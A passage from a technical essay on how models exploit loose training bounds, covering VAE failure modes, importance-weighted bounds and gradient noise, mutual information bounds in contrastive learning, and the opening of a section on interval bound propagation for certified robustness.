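*Failure Modes of Variational Autoencoders and Their Effects on Downstream Tasks* (Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2020) proves that a wrong model can have the best ELBO even when the networks can represent the true one. This happens when the true model's posterior is hard to approximate for a large share of the data and no model with simpler posteriors fits the data equally well. A better optimizer would not help, because the wrong model is the global optimum.

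They illustrate this with small artificial datasets in which a one-dimensional code traces a curve in the plane. One curve is a figure eight, and very different codes map to points near its centre, where the data are dense. The posterior there has more than one peak, which a single bell curve can't match, and the trained VAE distorts the figure. Half of the training runs started from the true parameters, so bad starting points don't explain the distortion.

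Two other datasets each fail one of the conditions. On a circle, only a few points have ambiguous codes, and the VAE learns the distribution well. On a curve shaped like an absolute-value function, the true posteriors are complicated, but a different decoder produces the same data with simple posteriors. The VAE learns that decoder, which is a problem only if someone needs the original codes.

People often choose a VAE's noise variance and code size by maximizing the ELBO, which can also give the wrong values. In another example, Yacoby and colleagues trained a VAE with the noise variance fixed at its true value, 0.01, and then computed the variance that would maximize the ELBO, which was 0.014. When they trained the variance together with the networks, it reached 0.020. They also embedded the figure eight in five dimensions and compared VAEs with different code sizes. The negative ELBO on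 test data (lower is better) was −0.127 with the correct single code dimension and −0.260 with two. The extra dimension had absorbed some of the noise, which made the posteriors simpler.

A more flexible encoder distribution should reduce these distortions, but it isn't guaranteed to. Shekhovtsov and colleagues cite Turner and Sahani's analysis of linear state-space models, in which a simple approximation can bias the parameters less than a more complicated one. The same is true in the time-series example of Turner and colleagues.

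### Where the gap comes from

An encoder can miss the true posterior for two reasons. Its family of distributions may not contain a good match, or the family may contain one that the encoder fails to output. The second error comes from *amortization*, the use of one network to produce approximate posteriors for all examples instead of fitting each example separately. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, separate the two. Write q for the encoder's output and q* for the best member of its family for a given x. Then

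log p(x) − ELBO(q) = [log p(x) − ELBO(q*)] + [ELBO(q*) − ELBO(q)]

The first bracket is the *approximation gap* and the second is the *amortization gap*.

To find q*, they optimized the approximate posterior separately for each of 1,000 training images. They used only 100 images for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs that they reduced to one bit per colour channel. They estimated log p(x) with two much tighter lower bounds and took the higher value. The table shows the gaps in nats for VAEs whose encoders output independent bell curves. Its last row comes from VAEs that they trained with a far more flexible family of approximate posteriors and then fitted with independent bell curves.

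| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10, one bit per channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation gap | 1.43 | 3.06 | 14.75 |
| Amortization gap | 1.34 | 4.22 | 37.47 |
| Total gap | 2.77 | 7.28 | 52.22 |
| Best bell-curve fit to a model trained with the flexible family | 24.60 | 35.05 | 41.06 |

The approximation gap looks modest because training made the posteriors in the first three rows simple enough for independent bell curves to fit fairly well. The last row shows that the same bell curves fit the posteriors of the other models very badly. Cremer and colleagues conclude that the decoder accommodates the approximation. Larger decoders do this more easily. On MNIST, the approximation gap was 3.90 with no hidden layers in the decoder, 1.83 with two and 1.63 with four.

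This accommodation seems to have reduced the likelihood only a little here. Training log-likelihood with the flexible family was 0.9 nats better on MNIST, less than 0.1 better on Fashion-MNIST, and 3.7 worse on CIFAR-10. That fits the theory of Yacoby and colleagues, since a large decoder can often model the same images in another way that has simpler posteriors.

The flexible family also needed the right training schedule. Cremer and colleagues normally raised the weight of the entropy term gradually from 0 to 1. When they used the full weight from the start on Fashion-MNIST, the best bell-curve fit to the flexibly trained model was off by 2.9 nats instead of 35, but the log-likelihood was more than 5 nats worse. Training with a flexible encoder therefore doesn't ensure that the decoder will develop posteriors too complex for a bell curve.

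Enlarging the encoder from 200 to 500 hidden units per layer reduced the amortization gap from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST. But larger encoders overfit. In a separate comparison, a model with a larger encoder had a clearly worse ELBO on held-out images than one with a flexible encoder, though the two models fitted those images about equally well.

Flexible families also reduce the amortization gap, because they add parameters. Cremer and colleagues fixed a trained decoder and gave it new encoders with no hidden layers. Replacing independent bell curves with a *normalizing flow*, which reshapes a simple distribution through a series of invertible steps, reduced the approximation gap from 1.91 to 0.43 and the amortization gap from 43.2 to 12.9. Researchers who attribute such gains to a better-shaped posterior may therefore be mistaken.

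### Averaging before taking the logarithm

The *importance-weighted autoencoder* (IWAE) of Burda and colleagues tightens the bound without changing either network. For each example it draws K codes from the encoder, computes their importance weights w₁ to w_K, and averages the weights before taking the logarithm:

L_K = average of log[(w₁ + … + w_K)/K]

When K = 1, L_K is the ELBO. For larger K, the expected value of the mean weight is still p(x), so L_K is also a lower bound on log p(x).

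To see why more samples tighten it, take three weights. Their mean is also the mean of the three pairwise means. The logarithm of a mean is at least the mean of the logarithms, and the logarithm of each pairwise mean averages to L₂. So L₃ is at least L₂, and the same argument takes any K to K + 1. If the weights are bounded, L_K approaches log p(x) as K grows. For large K the gap is roughly

Var(w) / (2K p(x)²)

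so doubling the number of samples halves it.

The two-value example shows the effect. In model A the weight is 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. Two draws give a mean weight of 0.8 with probability ¼, 0.5 with probability ½, and 0.2 with probability ¼. Hence

L₂ = ¼ log 0.8 + ½ log 0.5 + ¼ log 0.2 = −0.805

Model B's weight is always 0.45, so its bound stays at −0.799. The last column of the table gives the initial slope of the bound as training moves from A toward B, with the prior still used as the approximate posterior.

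| K | Bound for A | Gap for A | Bound for B | Initial slope from A toward B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.916 | 0.223 | −0.799 | +0.41 |
| 2 | −0.805 | 0.112 | −0.799 | +0.15 |
| 3 | −0.764 | 0.071 | −0.799 | +0.05 |
| 5 | −0.733 | 0.040 | −0.799 | −0.02 |
| Exact log-probability | −0.693 | 0 | −0.799 | −0.10 |

Two samples halve the gap but still leave B slightly ahead. With three, the bound correctly ranks A first, but training that starts at A would still move toward B because the bound's slope at A is positive until K = 5.

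Burda and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and Omniglot with a 50-dimensional code. They counted a code dimension as active if the encoder's mean for it had a variance above 0.01 across examples. They estimated log p(x) on test data using the same kind of bound with 5,000 samples.

| Training objective | MNIST, −log p(x) | Active dimensions | Omniglot, −log p(x) | Active dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
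| ELBO, one sample | 86.76 | 19 | 108.11 | 28 |
| ELBO, gradient averaged over 50 samples | 86.35 | 20 | 107.80 | 28 |
| L₅ | 85.54 | 22 | 106.12 | 34 |
| L₅₀ | 84.78 | 25 | 104.67 | 41 |

The second row is a control that uses as many samples as the last row, but only to reduce the noise in the ELBO's gradient. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the tighter bound.

They also switched objectives partway through training. A VAE that continued on L₅₀ improved from 86.76 to 84.88 and went from 19 active dimensions to 22. An IWAE that continued on the ELBO worsened from 84.78 to 86.02 and went from 25 active dimensions to 23. The second result is strong evidence that the ELBO itself favours the poorer model, since training on it started from a better model and moved away. Even with 50 samples, half of the code dimensions remained inactive on MNIST.

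On Yacoby and colleagues' artificial datasets, the IWAE learned the figure eight much better than the VAE, though still imperfectly with 20 samples. It also no longer favored extra code dimensions. When some examples had labels, however, the IWAE could overfit. In one dataset, two groups of points lay along the same semicircle with different densities. The VAE learned almost the same function for both groups. The IWAE distinguished the groups but fitted functions that were too irregular, and its overall distribution was considerably worse. The pull toward simple posteriors had apparently acted as regularization, and the tighter bound weakened that pull.

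### Why the encoder learns less from a tighter bound

*Tighter Variational Bounds are Not Necessarily Better* (Rainforth, Kosiorek and colleagues, 2018) showed that using more samples can harm the encoder's training, although the rows for L₅ and L₅₀ suggest using as many as the hardware allows. The argument concerns the *signal-to-noise ratio* of a gradient estimate, which is the absolute value of its average divided by its standard deviation. When the ratio is near zero, a training step is about as likely to move a parameter in the wrong direction as in the right one.

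As K goes to infinity, L_K becomes log p(x), and log p(x) doesn't depend on the encoder. The encoder's average gradient must therefore shrink to zero, and it does so in proportion to 1/K. The standard deviation shrinks too, but only in proportion to 1/√K. For the decoder, the average gradient approaches the gradient of log p(x), which is generally not zero. For large K this gives

| | Average gradient | Standard deviation | Signal-to-noise ratio |
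|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | approaches a constant | 1/√K | √K |
| Encoder | 1/K | 1/√K | 1/√K |

Increasing K a hundredfold thus improves the signal-to-noise ratio of the decoder's gradient estimate by a factor of ten and worsens the encoder's by the same factor. Averaging M independent estimates of the same bound instead multiplies both ratios by √M, and a larger batch of training examples has the same effect.

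More samples do improve the direction of the encoder's average gradient. For large K, it points toward lower variance of the importance weights, which is the right goal if the encoder is meant to help estimate p(x). Adding samples therefore gives a better average direction but a noisier estimate of it.

Rainforth and colleagues tested this on a model with 20 code dimensions and only Gaussian distributions, so they could calculate the optimum exactly. They estimated the gradient 10,000 times at a point near the optimum. The encoder's signal-to-noise ratio fell as 1/√K, as predicted, from K = 1 sample onward. Because using more samples can also give the average gradient a better direction, they then measured how well the estimates aligned with the average gradient at K = 1,000. The encoder's estimates still got worse with more samples.

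The decoder's signal-to-noise ratio fell at first and rose only at larger K, because the ELBO's average gradient at this point was larger than the gradient of the true log-likelihood and had the opposite sign. As K increased, the average gradient had to cross zero, where the ratio is also zero. The dip was therefore a by-product of correcting the gradient's sign, as in the two-value example.

They proposed three objectives that use the same set of weights differently:

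- **MIWAE** splits the samples into M groups, computes the importance-weighted bound for each group, and averages the results.
- **PIWAE** trains the decoder on one bound that uses all the samples and the encoder on the average over groups.
- **CIWAE** trains both networks on β times the ELBO plus (1 − β) times L_K, so the encoder's average gradient doesn't vanish for large K.

All methods used 64 samples per example on MNIST. The table gives test-data averages over four runs, with log p(x) estimated from 5,000 samples.

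| Training objective | L₆₄ | Estimated log p(x) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELBO | −86.69 | −86.21 | 0.47 |
| L₆₄ | −86.11 | −84.52 | 1.59 |
| MIWAE, four groups of 16 | −85.60 | −84.56 | 1.04 |
| PIWAE, four groups of 16 for the encoder | −85.68 | −84.40 | 1.27 |
| CIWAE, β = 0.05 | −85.91 | −84.57 | 1.34 |

The most surprising result is in the L₆₄ column, where a model trained directly on L₆₄ scored worse than models trained on the mixtures, trailing MIWAE by 0.5 nats. The optimizer did a poor job of raising L₆₄. The gap between the bound and the target can't explain the result, because the models were compared on the bound itself.

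The evidence for better decoders is weaker. The four methods that use importance weighting did not differ significantly in log p(x), and all four did far better than the ELBO. The ELBO-trained model has the smallest difference between log p(x) and L₆₄, partly because it is a simpler model whose posterior is easier to approximate. The results in this table are a good reason to avoid L₆₄ if the encoder is needed, but little reason to avoid it if only the decoder matters.

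### Repairing the gradient and keeping the bound

Rainforth and colleagues' result applies to the standard estimate of the gradient, but a bound's gradient can have many estimates with the same average and different noise. Tucker and colleagues proposed a better one in 2018, the *doubly reparameterized gradient*.

A VAE normally draws a code by *reparameterization*: it draws noise ε from a fixed distribution and sets z = μ + σε, so the program can differentiate z with respect to the encoder's parameters φ. These parameters affect log w = log p(x,z) − log q(z|x) in two ways, by moving z and by changing the formula for q. Write v_k for the share of the kth weight in the total, w_k/(w₁ + … + w_K). The standard gradient for the encoder is

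Σ v_k [(∂log w_k/∂z_k)(∂z_k/∂φ) − ∂log q(z_k|x)/∂φ]

The last term accounts for the change in the formula for q. With one sample its average is zero, so it adds only noise and one can drop it. With several samples it has a nonzero average, because v_k depends on z_k. Applying reparameterization a second time shows that v_k ∂log q(z_k|x)/∂φ has the same average as

(v_k − v_k²)(∂log w_k/∂z_k)(∂z_k/∂φ)

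Substituting this leaves

Σ v_k² (∂log w_k/∂z_k)(∂z_k/∂φ)

The average gradient hasn't changed, so it still shrinks as 1/K. But when the weights are similar, each v_k² is about 1/K², and the standard deviation of the sum shrinks as 1/K^(3/2). The encoder's signal-to-noise ratio therefore grows as √K instead of shrinking. The estimate also has no noise if the encoder matches the posterior exactly, because every weight then equals p(x) for any z, which makes every term zero. *Generative Adversarial Networks for High-Dimensional Item Factor Analysis* (2025), which applies importance weighting to models of test-takers' answers, recommends this estimator for the same reason.

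The method needs codes that the program can differentiate, so it doesn't work for discrete codes such as categories or sampled text. For these, training usually relies on the *score-function* gradient, also known as REINFORCE, which multiplies the score of a set of samples by the gradient of their log-probability. Daudel, Tran and Zhang (2026), in *Control Variate Design for Score-Function Gradient Estimators in Importance-Weighted Variational Inference*, show that the variance of its plain form generally grows in proportion to the number of samples, K.

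The usual fix subtracts a baseline for each sample, an estimate of what the log of the mean weight would have been without that sample's influence. A standard method, VIMCO, computes this baseline by replacing the sample's weight with an average of the other weights. Daudel and colleagues prove that this reduces the variance to order 1/K but that the signal-to-noise ratio still shrinks as 1/√K, the same rate that Rainforth and colleagues found for ordinary reparameterization.

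The choice of replacement matters a great deal. Replacing the weight with zero, as Liévin and colleagues proposed in 2020, makes the variance fall as 1/K³ and the signal-to-noise ratio grow as √K. Daudel and colleagues prove this rate and improve the baseline so that the noise also vanishes when the encoder matches the posterior. Discrete codes can therefore have the same rate as the doubly reparameterized gradient, though the constants may differ.

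The large-K theory also doesn't specify how many samples are needed before it applies. Daudel and colleagues measured gradients in a *sigmoid belief network*, a generative model with binary codes, trained on MNIST. With up to 8,192 samples, the predicted separation between the good and bad baselines for L_K had not appeared. When a few weights dominate the total, most samples contribute almost nothing, and training never reaches the regime the theory describes.

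### When more samples help

If the optimizer maximizes L_K, more samples eventually remove the distortion of the decoder. In *On the Asymptotics of Importance Weighted Variational Inference*, Cherief-Abdellatif, Douc and colleagues (2025) study the exact maximizers of L_K, leaving gradient noise aside. They prove that the model's parameters converge to the maximum-likelihood solution as the number of observations n and the number of samples K both go to infinity. For the estimates to be as precise as maximum likelihood, K must also grow fast enough with n, because more data shrinks the statistical error and makes a fixed bias from the gap more noticeable. The required rate lies between √n and n, depending on how heavy-tailed the importance weights are.

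Their simulations estimate one parameter from 100 observations, each the sum of that parameter, a skewed latent variable and bell-curve noise. The mean squared error fell from 0.0396 with 10 samples to 0.0250 with 100 and 0.0236 with 500. At 500 samples, 95% confidence intervals based on maximum-likelihood theory contained the true value 94.6% of the time.

The same model has an exception at K = 1. The gap is largest there, but its average slope at the true parameter is zero, so the ELBO still peaks on average at exactly the true parameter. One sample therefore gives no bias, while ten samples give a clear one. More samples always tighten the bound, but they don't always reduce the bias.

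A good signal-to-noise ratio does not fully solve the problem of noise in training. Daudel and colleagues found that, with the improved estimators, 10 samples gave a smaller final error than 100 in a simple bell-curve test. With K samples, the encoder's average gradient still shrinks as 1/K, and an optimizer with a fixed learning rate doesn't necessarily benefit from a gradient that is less noisy relative to its size but much smaller.

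They get around this by tempering the weights. They raise each weight to the power 1 − α, average the results, take the logarithm, and divide it by 1 − α. At α = 0 this gives L_K, and as α approaches 1 it gives the ELBO. Values in between give a looser lower bound than L_K, but one whose encoder gradient generally doesn't vanish as K grows. In the sigmoid belief network with 50 samples, α = 0.9 raised the log-likelihood fastest at first. Runs with 0.5 and 0.7 later overtook it, but 0.9 kept the highest ELBO throughout, so choosing α by the final ELBO would have picked a run with a lower log-likelihood.

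A sensible schedule therefore starts with a looser bound and tightens it as the encoder improves. Daudel and colleagues did this to infer the three unknown parameters of a model of daily volatility in the exchange rate between the Australian and US dollars. With 100 samples per step for every method, training on the tightening bound took 782 steps on average, compared with 1,499 for the ELBO. They then used each fitted distribution to draw importance-weighted samples from the posterior. The ELBO's distribution was much too narrow, and its effective sample size was only 5% of the number of samples drawn, compared with 49.6% for the distribution trained on the tightening bound.

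## Mutual information bounds in representation learning

A VAE learns its codes while learning to reproduce the data. *Contrastive learning* needs no decoder. It trains an encoder on unlabelled data to give similar outputs to related inputs, such as two crops of one photograph, and different outputs to unrelated ones. People then use these outputs, called *representations*, for other tasks, often by training a simple classifier on them. The classifier's *downstream accuracy* is what the designer ultimately cares about, but it requires labels, so many contrastive methods have mutual information as their stated target. The mutual information of X and Y is

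I(X;Y) = average of log [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

with the average taken over pairs that occur together. This is the KL divergence from the joint distribution to one in which X and Y are independent. For example, suppose X and Y are two photographs of one person, drawn from 1,000 equally likely people, and the photographs share nothing except the person's identity. Their mutual information is log 1,000, or 6.91 nats.

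In *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization* (2018), Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues trained encoders to maximize the mutual information between the encoder's input and output. A common variant takes two *views* of the same input, such as two crops of an image, and maximizes the mutual information between their representations. Researchers hope that the views share the image's content but not its noise.

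An encoder can maximize the mutual information between the representations of two views without learning anything, by copying its input. Encoding can't add information, so the representations share at most as much information as the views do, and copying preserves all of it. Hjelm and colleagues found that building knowledge of local image structure into the objective significantly improved downstream results.

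### The InfoNCE bound and its ceiling

The densities in the definition are unknown, so training uses a lower bound. The most popular one is *InfoNCE*, from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). For each x, take its true partner y₁ and K − 1 unrelated candidates, usually from other examples in the batch. A function f(x,y), the *critic*, scores each pair. Then compute

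r = e^f(x,y₁) / (mean of e^f(x,y) over all K candidates)

InfoNCE = average of log r

This equals log K minus the usual classification loss for picking the true partner out of K candidates.

Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, gave the first proof that InfoNCE is a lower bound on mutual information. The main step is to ask what r would be if y₁ were unrelated to x as well. All K candidates would then be interchangeable, so their ratios would have the same average. The K ratios always add up to K, so that average is 1. Multiplying the probability of K unrelated candidates by r therefore gives a valid probability distribution, which we can call q. If p is the actual distribution, in which y₁ is the true partner, then

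I(X;Y) = InfoNCE + KL(p ‖ q)

As with the ELBO, the gap is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative.

InfoNCE has a ceiling because the denominator of r is a mean over all K candidates, including the true partner. The mean is therefore at least 1/K of the numerator, so r can't exceed K and InfoNCE can't exceed log K. With 64 candidates the limit is 4.16 nats, whatever the true mutual information. In the photograph example, the best possible critic gives a high score to every photograph of the right person, so it fails only when an unrelated candidate happens to show that person too.

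| Number of people | True mutual information | Highest InfoNCE with 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 1.36 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.59 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 4.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 4.16 |

Between the last two rows, the mutual information doubles but the bound rises by only 0.04. Raising the ceiling to 13.82 would take a million candidates.

InfoNCE underestimates the mutual information even when the ceiling is high enough, as the second row shows. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, explain that InfoNCE is a tight bound on a different divergence, which stays below the mutual information for any finite K. However, their formula seems to overstate the shortfall. For four people and four candidates, it limits InfoNCE to at most 0.83 nats, but direct calculation gives 0.92 for the best critic.

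### Bias, variance and a limit on guarantees

Other bounds have no such ceiling. The *NWJ* bound, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, is the average of f over true pairs minus 1/e times the average of e^f over unrelated pairs. With the best critic it equals the mutual information, but estimates of it can be very noisy. Suppose we estimate the second average from 64 unrelated pairs in the example with 1,000 people. In about 94% of batches, no unrelated pair shows the same person, and the estimate is 7.91. In about 6%, one pair does, and the estimate is −7.72. The average over many batches is the correct 6.91, but the estimate from any single batch is off by at least 1.

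Poole and colleagues measured this trade-off on 20-dimensional Gaussian data with known mutual information. InfoNCE had low variance, but once its estimate reached the ceiling, its bias grew with the mutual information. NWJ had no bias with the best critic but high variance. They also built a family of bounds between the two, in which a parameter α raises the ceiling to log(K/α), where K is the number of candidates. On the harder of two test problems, α = 0.01 gave the best estimates, with a ceiling of 8.76 nats for K = 64. None of the bounds had both low bias and low variance when the mutual information was large and the batch was small.

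For training, an accurate gradient matters more than an accurate estimate of mutual information. Poole and colleagues found that bounds close to InfoNCE gave more accurate gradients when batch size and mutual information were small, and bounds close to NWJ gave more accurate gradients when both were large.

Another popular estimator, MINE, uses the Donsker–Varadhan bound, which subtracts the log of the average of e^f. Poole and colleagues point out that if this average is replaced with a sample average, the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The estimate is also noisy. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) describes a variant, SMILE, that clips the critic's scores before taking exponentials to reduce the influence of outliers.

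Better formulas can't remove the problem entirely. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any procedure that turns N samples into a number and that, for every possible distribution, stays at or below the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. They prove that for N ≥ 50, whatever distribution the samples come from, the number is at most

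2 ln N + 5

with probability at least 0.96. A million samples can therefore guarantee about 33 nats at most, and guaranteeing 100 nats would take more than 10²⁰.

The proof starts from a distribution with high entropy and replaces its many rare values with on the order of N² equally likely ones, where N is the number of samples. The new distribution has an entropy of at most about 2 ln N plus a constant, and mutual information can't exceed entropy. In N samples, the rare values almost never repeat under either distribution, so the two are nearly impossible to tell apart. A procedure that gives a valid lower bound for the second distribution must therefore give a small one for the first.

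The theorem applies only to guarantees that hold for every distribution. It doesn't rule out guarantees under stronger assumptions, or good estimates without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos propose an estimator without a guarantee, which estimates two entropies separately and subtracts one from the other. The theorem also doesn't prevent training from raising mutual information, even when nobody can certify how much there is. Because of the exponential sample requirement, Ozair, Lynch and colleagues changed the target in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019), replacing the KL divergence with a Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

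### Better representations at constant mutual information

If contrastive learning worked by maximizing mutual information, these loose bounds would be a serious handicap. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues tested whether it does in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019). They split each MNIST digit into a top and a bottom half, trained an encoder for each half, and then trained a linear classifier to recognize the digit from the representation of the top half. A linear classifier on the raw pixels of the top half gets about 85% right, and a small neural network gets about 94%. They used both InfoNCE and NWJ, usually with a batch size of 128, and averaged results over 20 runs. The critic was usually *bilinear*, meaning it multiplies the two representations together through a single learned matrix.

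In the first experiment, the encoders were invertible by design. An invertible function loses no information, so the mutual information between the representations stayed equal to that between the two halves of the image throughout training. Yet both the bound and the downstream accuracy rose. In the identity ∇B = ∇L − ∇G, ∇L was zero, so the whole increase in the bound came from a smaller gap.

Training clearly exploited the gap here, and this helped. A plausible reason is that a bilinear critic can match the two halves only if the encoders arrange the information simply, and a linear classifier benefits from the same arrangement.

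Tschannen and colleagues then trained an encoder with the same invertible architecture to make linear classification as hard as possible. The encoder's output started close to a copy of the pixels. By the end of training, a linear classifier was clearly less accurate on that output than on the pixels themselves, although the mutual information was still at its maximum. Mutual information therefore can't be used to tell a convenient representation from a scrambled one. They add that a lossless image format such as PNG would also keep all the information, but a linear classifier would probably do badly on the compressed file.

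In another experiment, the encoders started out invertible but could become non-invertible during training. Mutual information therefore started at its maximum and could not rise, yet the bound and the accuracy both did. Meanwhile, the encoders became steadily harder to invert because they stretched some directions in the input far more than others.

The comparison of critics bears most directly on tightness. A critic with more capacity can come closer to the best possible critic and so allow a tighter bound. But Tschannen and colleagues found that simple critics with looser bounds can produce better representations. Perhaps a powerful critic can match pairs even when the encoder's output is poorly organized, so training does less to organize that output. Tighter bounds can also hurt VAE encoders and networks certified against tampered inputs, but for different reasons.

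Finally, they trained encoders with different architectures to the same value of the bound. Downstream accuracy still differed, and the architecture could matter more than the choice between the InfoNCE and NWJ estimators. So the value of the bound is a poor guide to the quality of a representation.

Tschannen and colleagues conclude that the properties of mutual information alone can't explain the success of these methods, which depends strongly on the encoder's architecture and the form of the critic. They suggest an alternative explanation based on *metric learning*, which trains a model to place matching examples closer together than non-matching ones. The experiments are small, though the comparisons of critics and of encoder architectures led to similar conclusions on CIFAR-10. The argument from invertible encoders doesn't depend on scale, because mutual information is constant across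 such encoders for any dataset.

### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, give a more precise account along these lines. They study encoders g whose outputs all have length 1, so that every representation is a point on a sphere. The critic is the dot product of two representations divided by a constant, the temperature. They measure two properties, and lower is better for both:

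alignment loss = average of ‖g(x) − g(y)‖² over matching pairs

uniformity loss = log of the average of e^(−2‖g(x) − g(y)‖²) over random pairs

Alignment is perfect when matching inputs have identical representations. The uniformity loss is lowest when the representations spread evenly over the sphere. Wang and Isola prove that as the number of unrelated candidates goes to infinity, the contrastive loss, after subtracting a constant, approaches the sum of two terms. Perfect alignment minimizes the first term, and perfect uniformity, if an encoder can achieve it, minimizes the second.

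The mutual information between g(x) and g(y) is the entropy of g(x) minus the entropy that remains once g(y) is known. Uniformity raises the first entropy. The second is low whenever g(y) predicts g(x), even if the two points are far apart. Alignment, unlike mutual information, also requires the points to be close.

To test this, they trained more than 500 encoders on images and text. Those with low values of both losses generally performed best on downstream tasks. They also took an encoder trained with a poor temperature and continued training it on one or both losses. Optimizing only one reduced accuracy, while optimizing both steadily improved it. This experiment is better evidence than the correlation across encoders because it changes the two properties directly. The table compares the best encoders trained on the contrastive loss alone with the best trained on only alignment and uniformity.

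| Task | Contrastive loss | Alignment and uniformity |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10 images | 80.46% | 81.15% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 72.80% | 74.60% |
| ImageNet, all classes | 67.5% | 67.69% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 77.51% | 73.76% |
| Sentiment of product reviews | 83.86% | 80.95% |

Wang and Isola describe the new losses as comparable or better, which is true for the images but not for the text, where they score three to four percentage points lower.

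Like mutual information, alignment and uniformity don't guarantee that a linear classifier can separate the classes. Even if an encoder is perfectly aligned and uniform, rearranging the sphere can scatter the images of each class, so that a linear classifier would fail, while keeping the points evenly spread and without separating matching views. Something else must keep similar images together, and the encoder's architecture is an obvious candidate.

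### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Ryu and colleagues tested whether a better estimate of mutual information gives better representations. The critic that maximizes InfoNCE learns the ratio p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y)) only up to an unknown factor that can depend on y. They determined that factor by adding a "none of these" option to the task of picking the true partner from a set of candidates. On benchmarks with Gaussian data, images and text, this method, *InfoNCE-anchor*, tracked the true mutual information more closely than the existing estimators did.

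The anchor did not improve the learned representations. Ryu and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and a linear classifier got 65.98% right with InfoNCE and 65.74% with the anchor. Accuracy fell to 61.69% when they used only one candidate at a time. Another variant, with a different scoring rule, has the correct ratio as its unique optimum in theory but reached only 4.33%, probably because it was hard to optimize. Ryu and colleagues conclude that the number of candidates and ease of optimization matter more than accurate estimation. The better estimator did help when they used its output directly to predict which proteins interact, and the anchor version had the best results on both groups of proteins they tried.

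Sabby, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization*, defend the older view. They derive two training methods from the Donsker–Varadhan bound, one that alternates between two encoders and one that updates a shared encoder. They show that many existing methods, including some that use no unrelated pairs, are instances or approximations of these two. Their theory explains features that people had treated as practical tricks, such as blocking the gradient through one encoder.

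The derivation relies on strong assumptions, and Sabby and colleagues acknowledge that one of them, concavity, doesn't hold globally for deep networks. Two of the methods, SimSiam and BYOL, also omit the bound's second term. They maximize only the average similarity of matching pairs, which an encoder can do by giving every input the same output, even though the mutual information is then zero. Sabby and colleagues argue that an extra network in these methods, the predictor, implicitly replaces the missing term. Even if they are right about where the methods come from, this is consistent with the results for invertible encoders, since a method can be derived from a bound on mutual information and still learn useful representations because of how it closes the gap.

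The older explanation remains common. *C²MOE* (2026), on recognizing emotions from incomplete data, calls maximizing mutual information a key factor behind the success of contrastive learning. *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (2026) correctly describes minimizing the InfoNCE loss as equivalent to maximizing a lower bound on mutual information, but adds that this encourages the encoder to preserve as much information as possible. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. In the experiment with initially invertible encoders, the bound rose while the encoder became harder to invert.

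## Certified robustness: networks that become easy to verify

VAEs and contrastive encoders train by raising a lower bound. *Certified training* lowers an upper bound on a loss, and the network again changes to suit the bound. Its purpose is to protect classifiers from *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake. Suppose an attacker may change every pixel of an image x by up to ε. For a network f and the correct label y, the target is the worst-case loss:

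max of loss(f(x′), y), over every x′ whose pixels all lie within ε of those of x

Researchers often use ε = 2/255 or 8/255, which means 2 or 8 of the 255 steps in a pixel's brightness.

Most of these networks use *ReLU* units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If a unit's input can have either sign within the permitted region, an exact solver may have to consider both cases, and n such units can require 2ⁿ combinations. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every network.

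*Adversarial training* uses gradient steps to search for a bad x′ and trains on the loss there. That loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so reducing it doesn't guarantee that the worst-case loss is small. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on a handwritten 8 that failed to change the network's answer after 200 gradient steps and 10 random restarts. An exhaustive search then found a permitted change to the image that made the network answer 2.

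### Interval bound propagation

*Interval bound propagation* (IBP) gives an upper bound. It computes a lowest and a highest possible value for every unit, one layer at a time, starting from x − ε and x + ε. For a linear layer with weights W and constants b, it describes each interval by its centre and radius:

new centre = W × old centre + b

new radius = |W| × old radius

Here |W| is W with the minus signs removed. At a ReLU, IBP applies the ReLU to both ends of the interval. After the last layer, it takes the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest for every other class, and the loss at those scores is the bound. If the correct class still has the highest score, no permitted change can alter the answer. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

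The intervals are loose because interval arithmetic treats units as if they varied independently. If x lies in [−1, 1], then x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] because it subtracts the highest value from the lowest and the lowest from the highest.

The same thing happens in a small network with one input x in [−1, 1], two hidden units and two classes. Let its margin, the correct class's score minus the other's, be

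m = ReLU(1 + s·x) + ReLU(1 − s·x) − 0.5

With s = 1, both hidden units have the interval [0, 2], so IBP puts m in [−0.5, 3.5] and can't certify the answer. But the two units are never 0 together, because the first is 0 only at x = −1 and the second only at x = 1. The x terms cancel, so m is always 1.5. The table shows what happens as training shrinks s, with log(1 + e^(−m)) as the loss.

| s | True lowest margin | IBP's lowest margin | True worst-case loss | IBP's bound on it |
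|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

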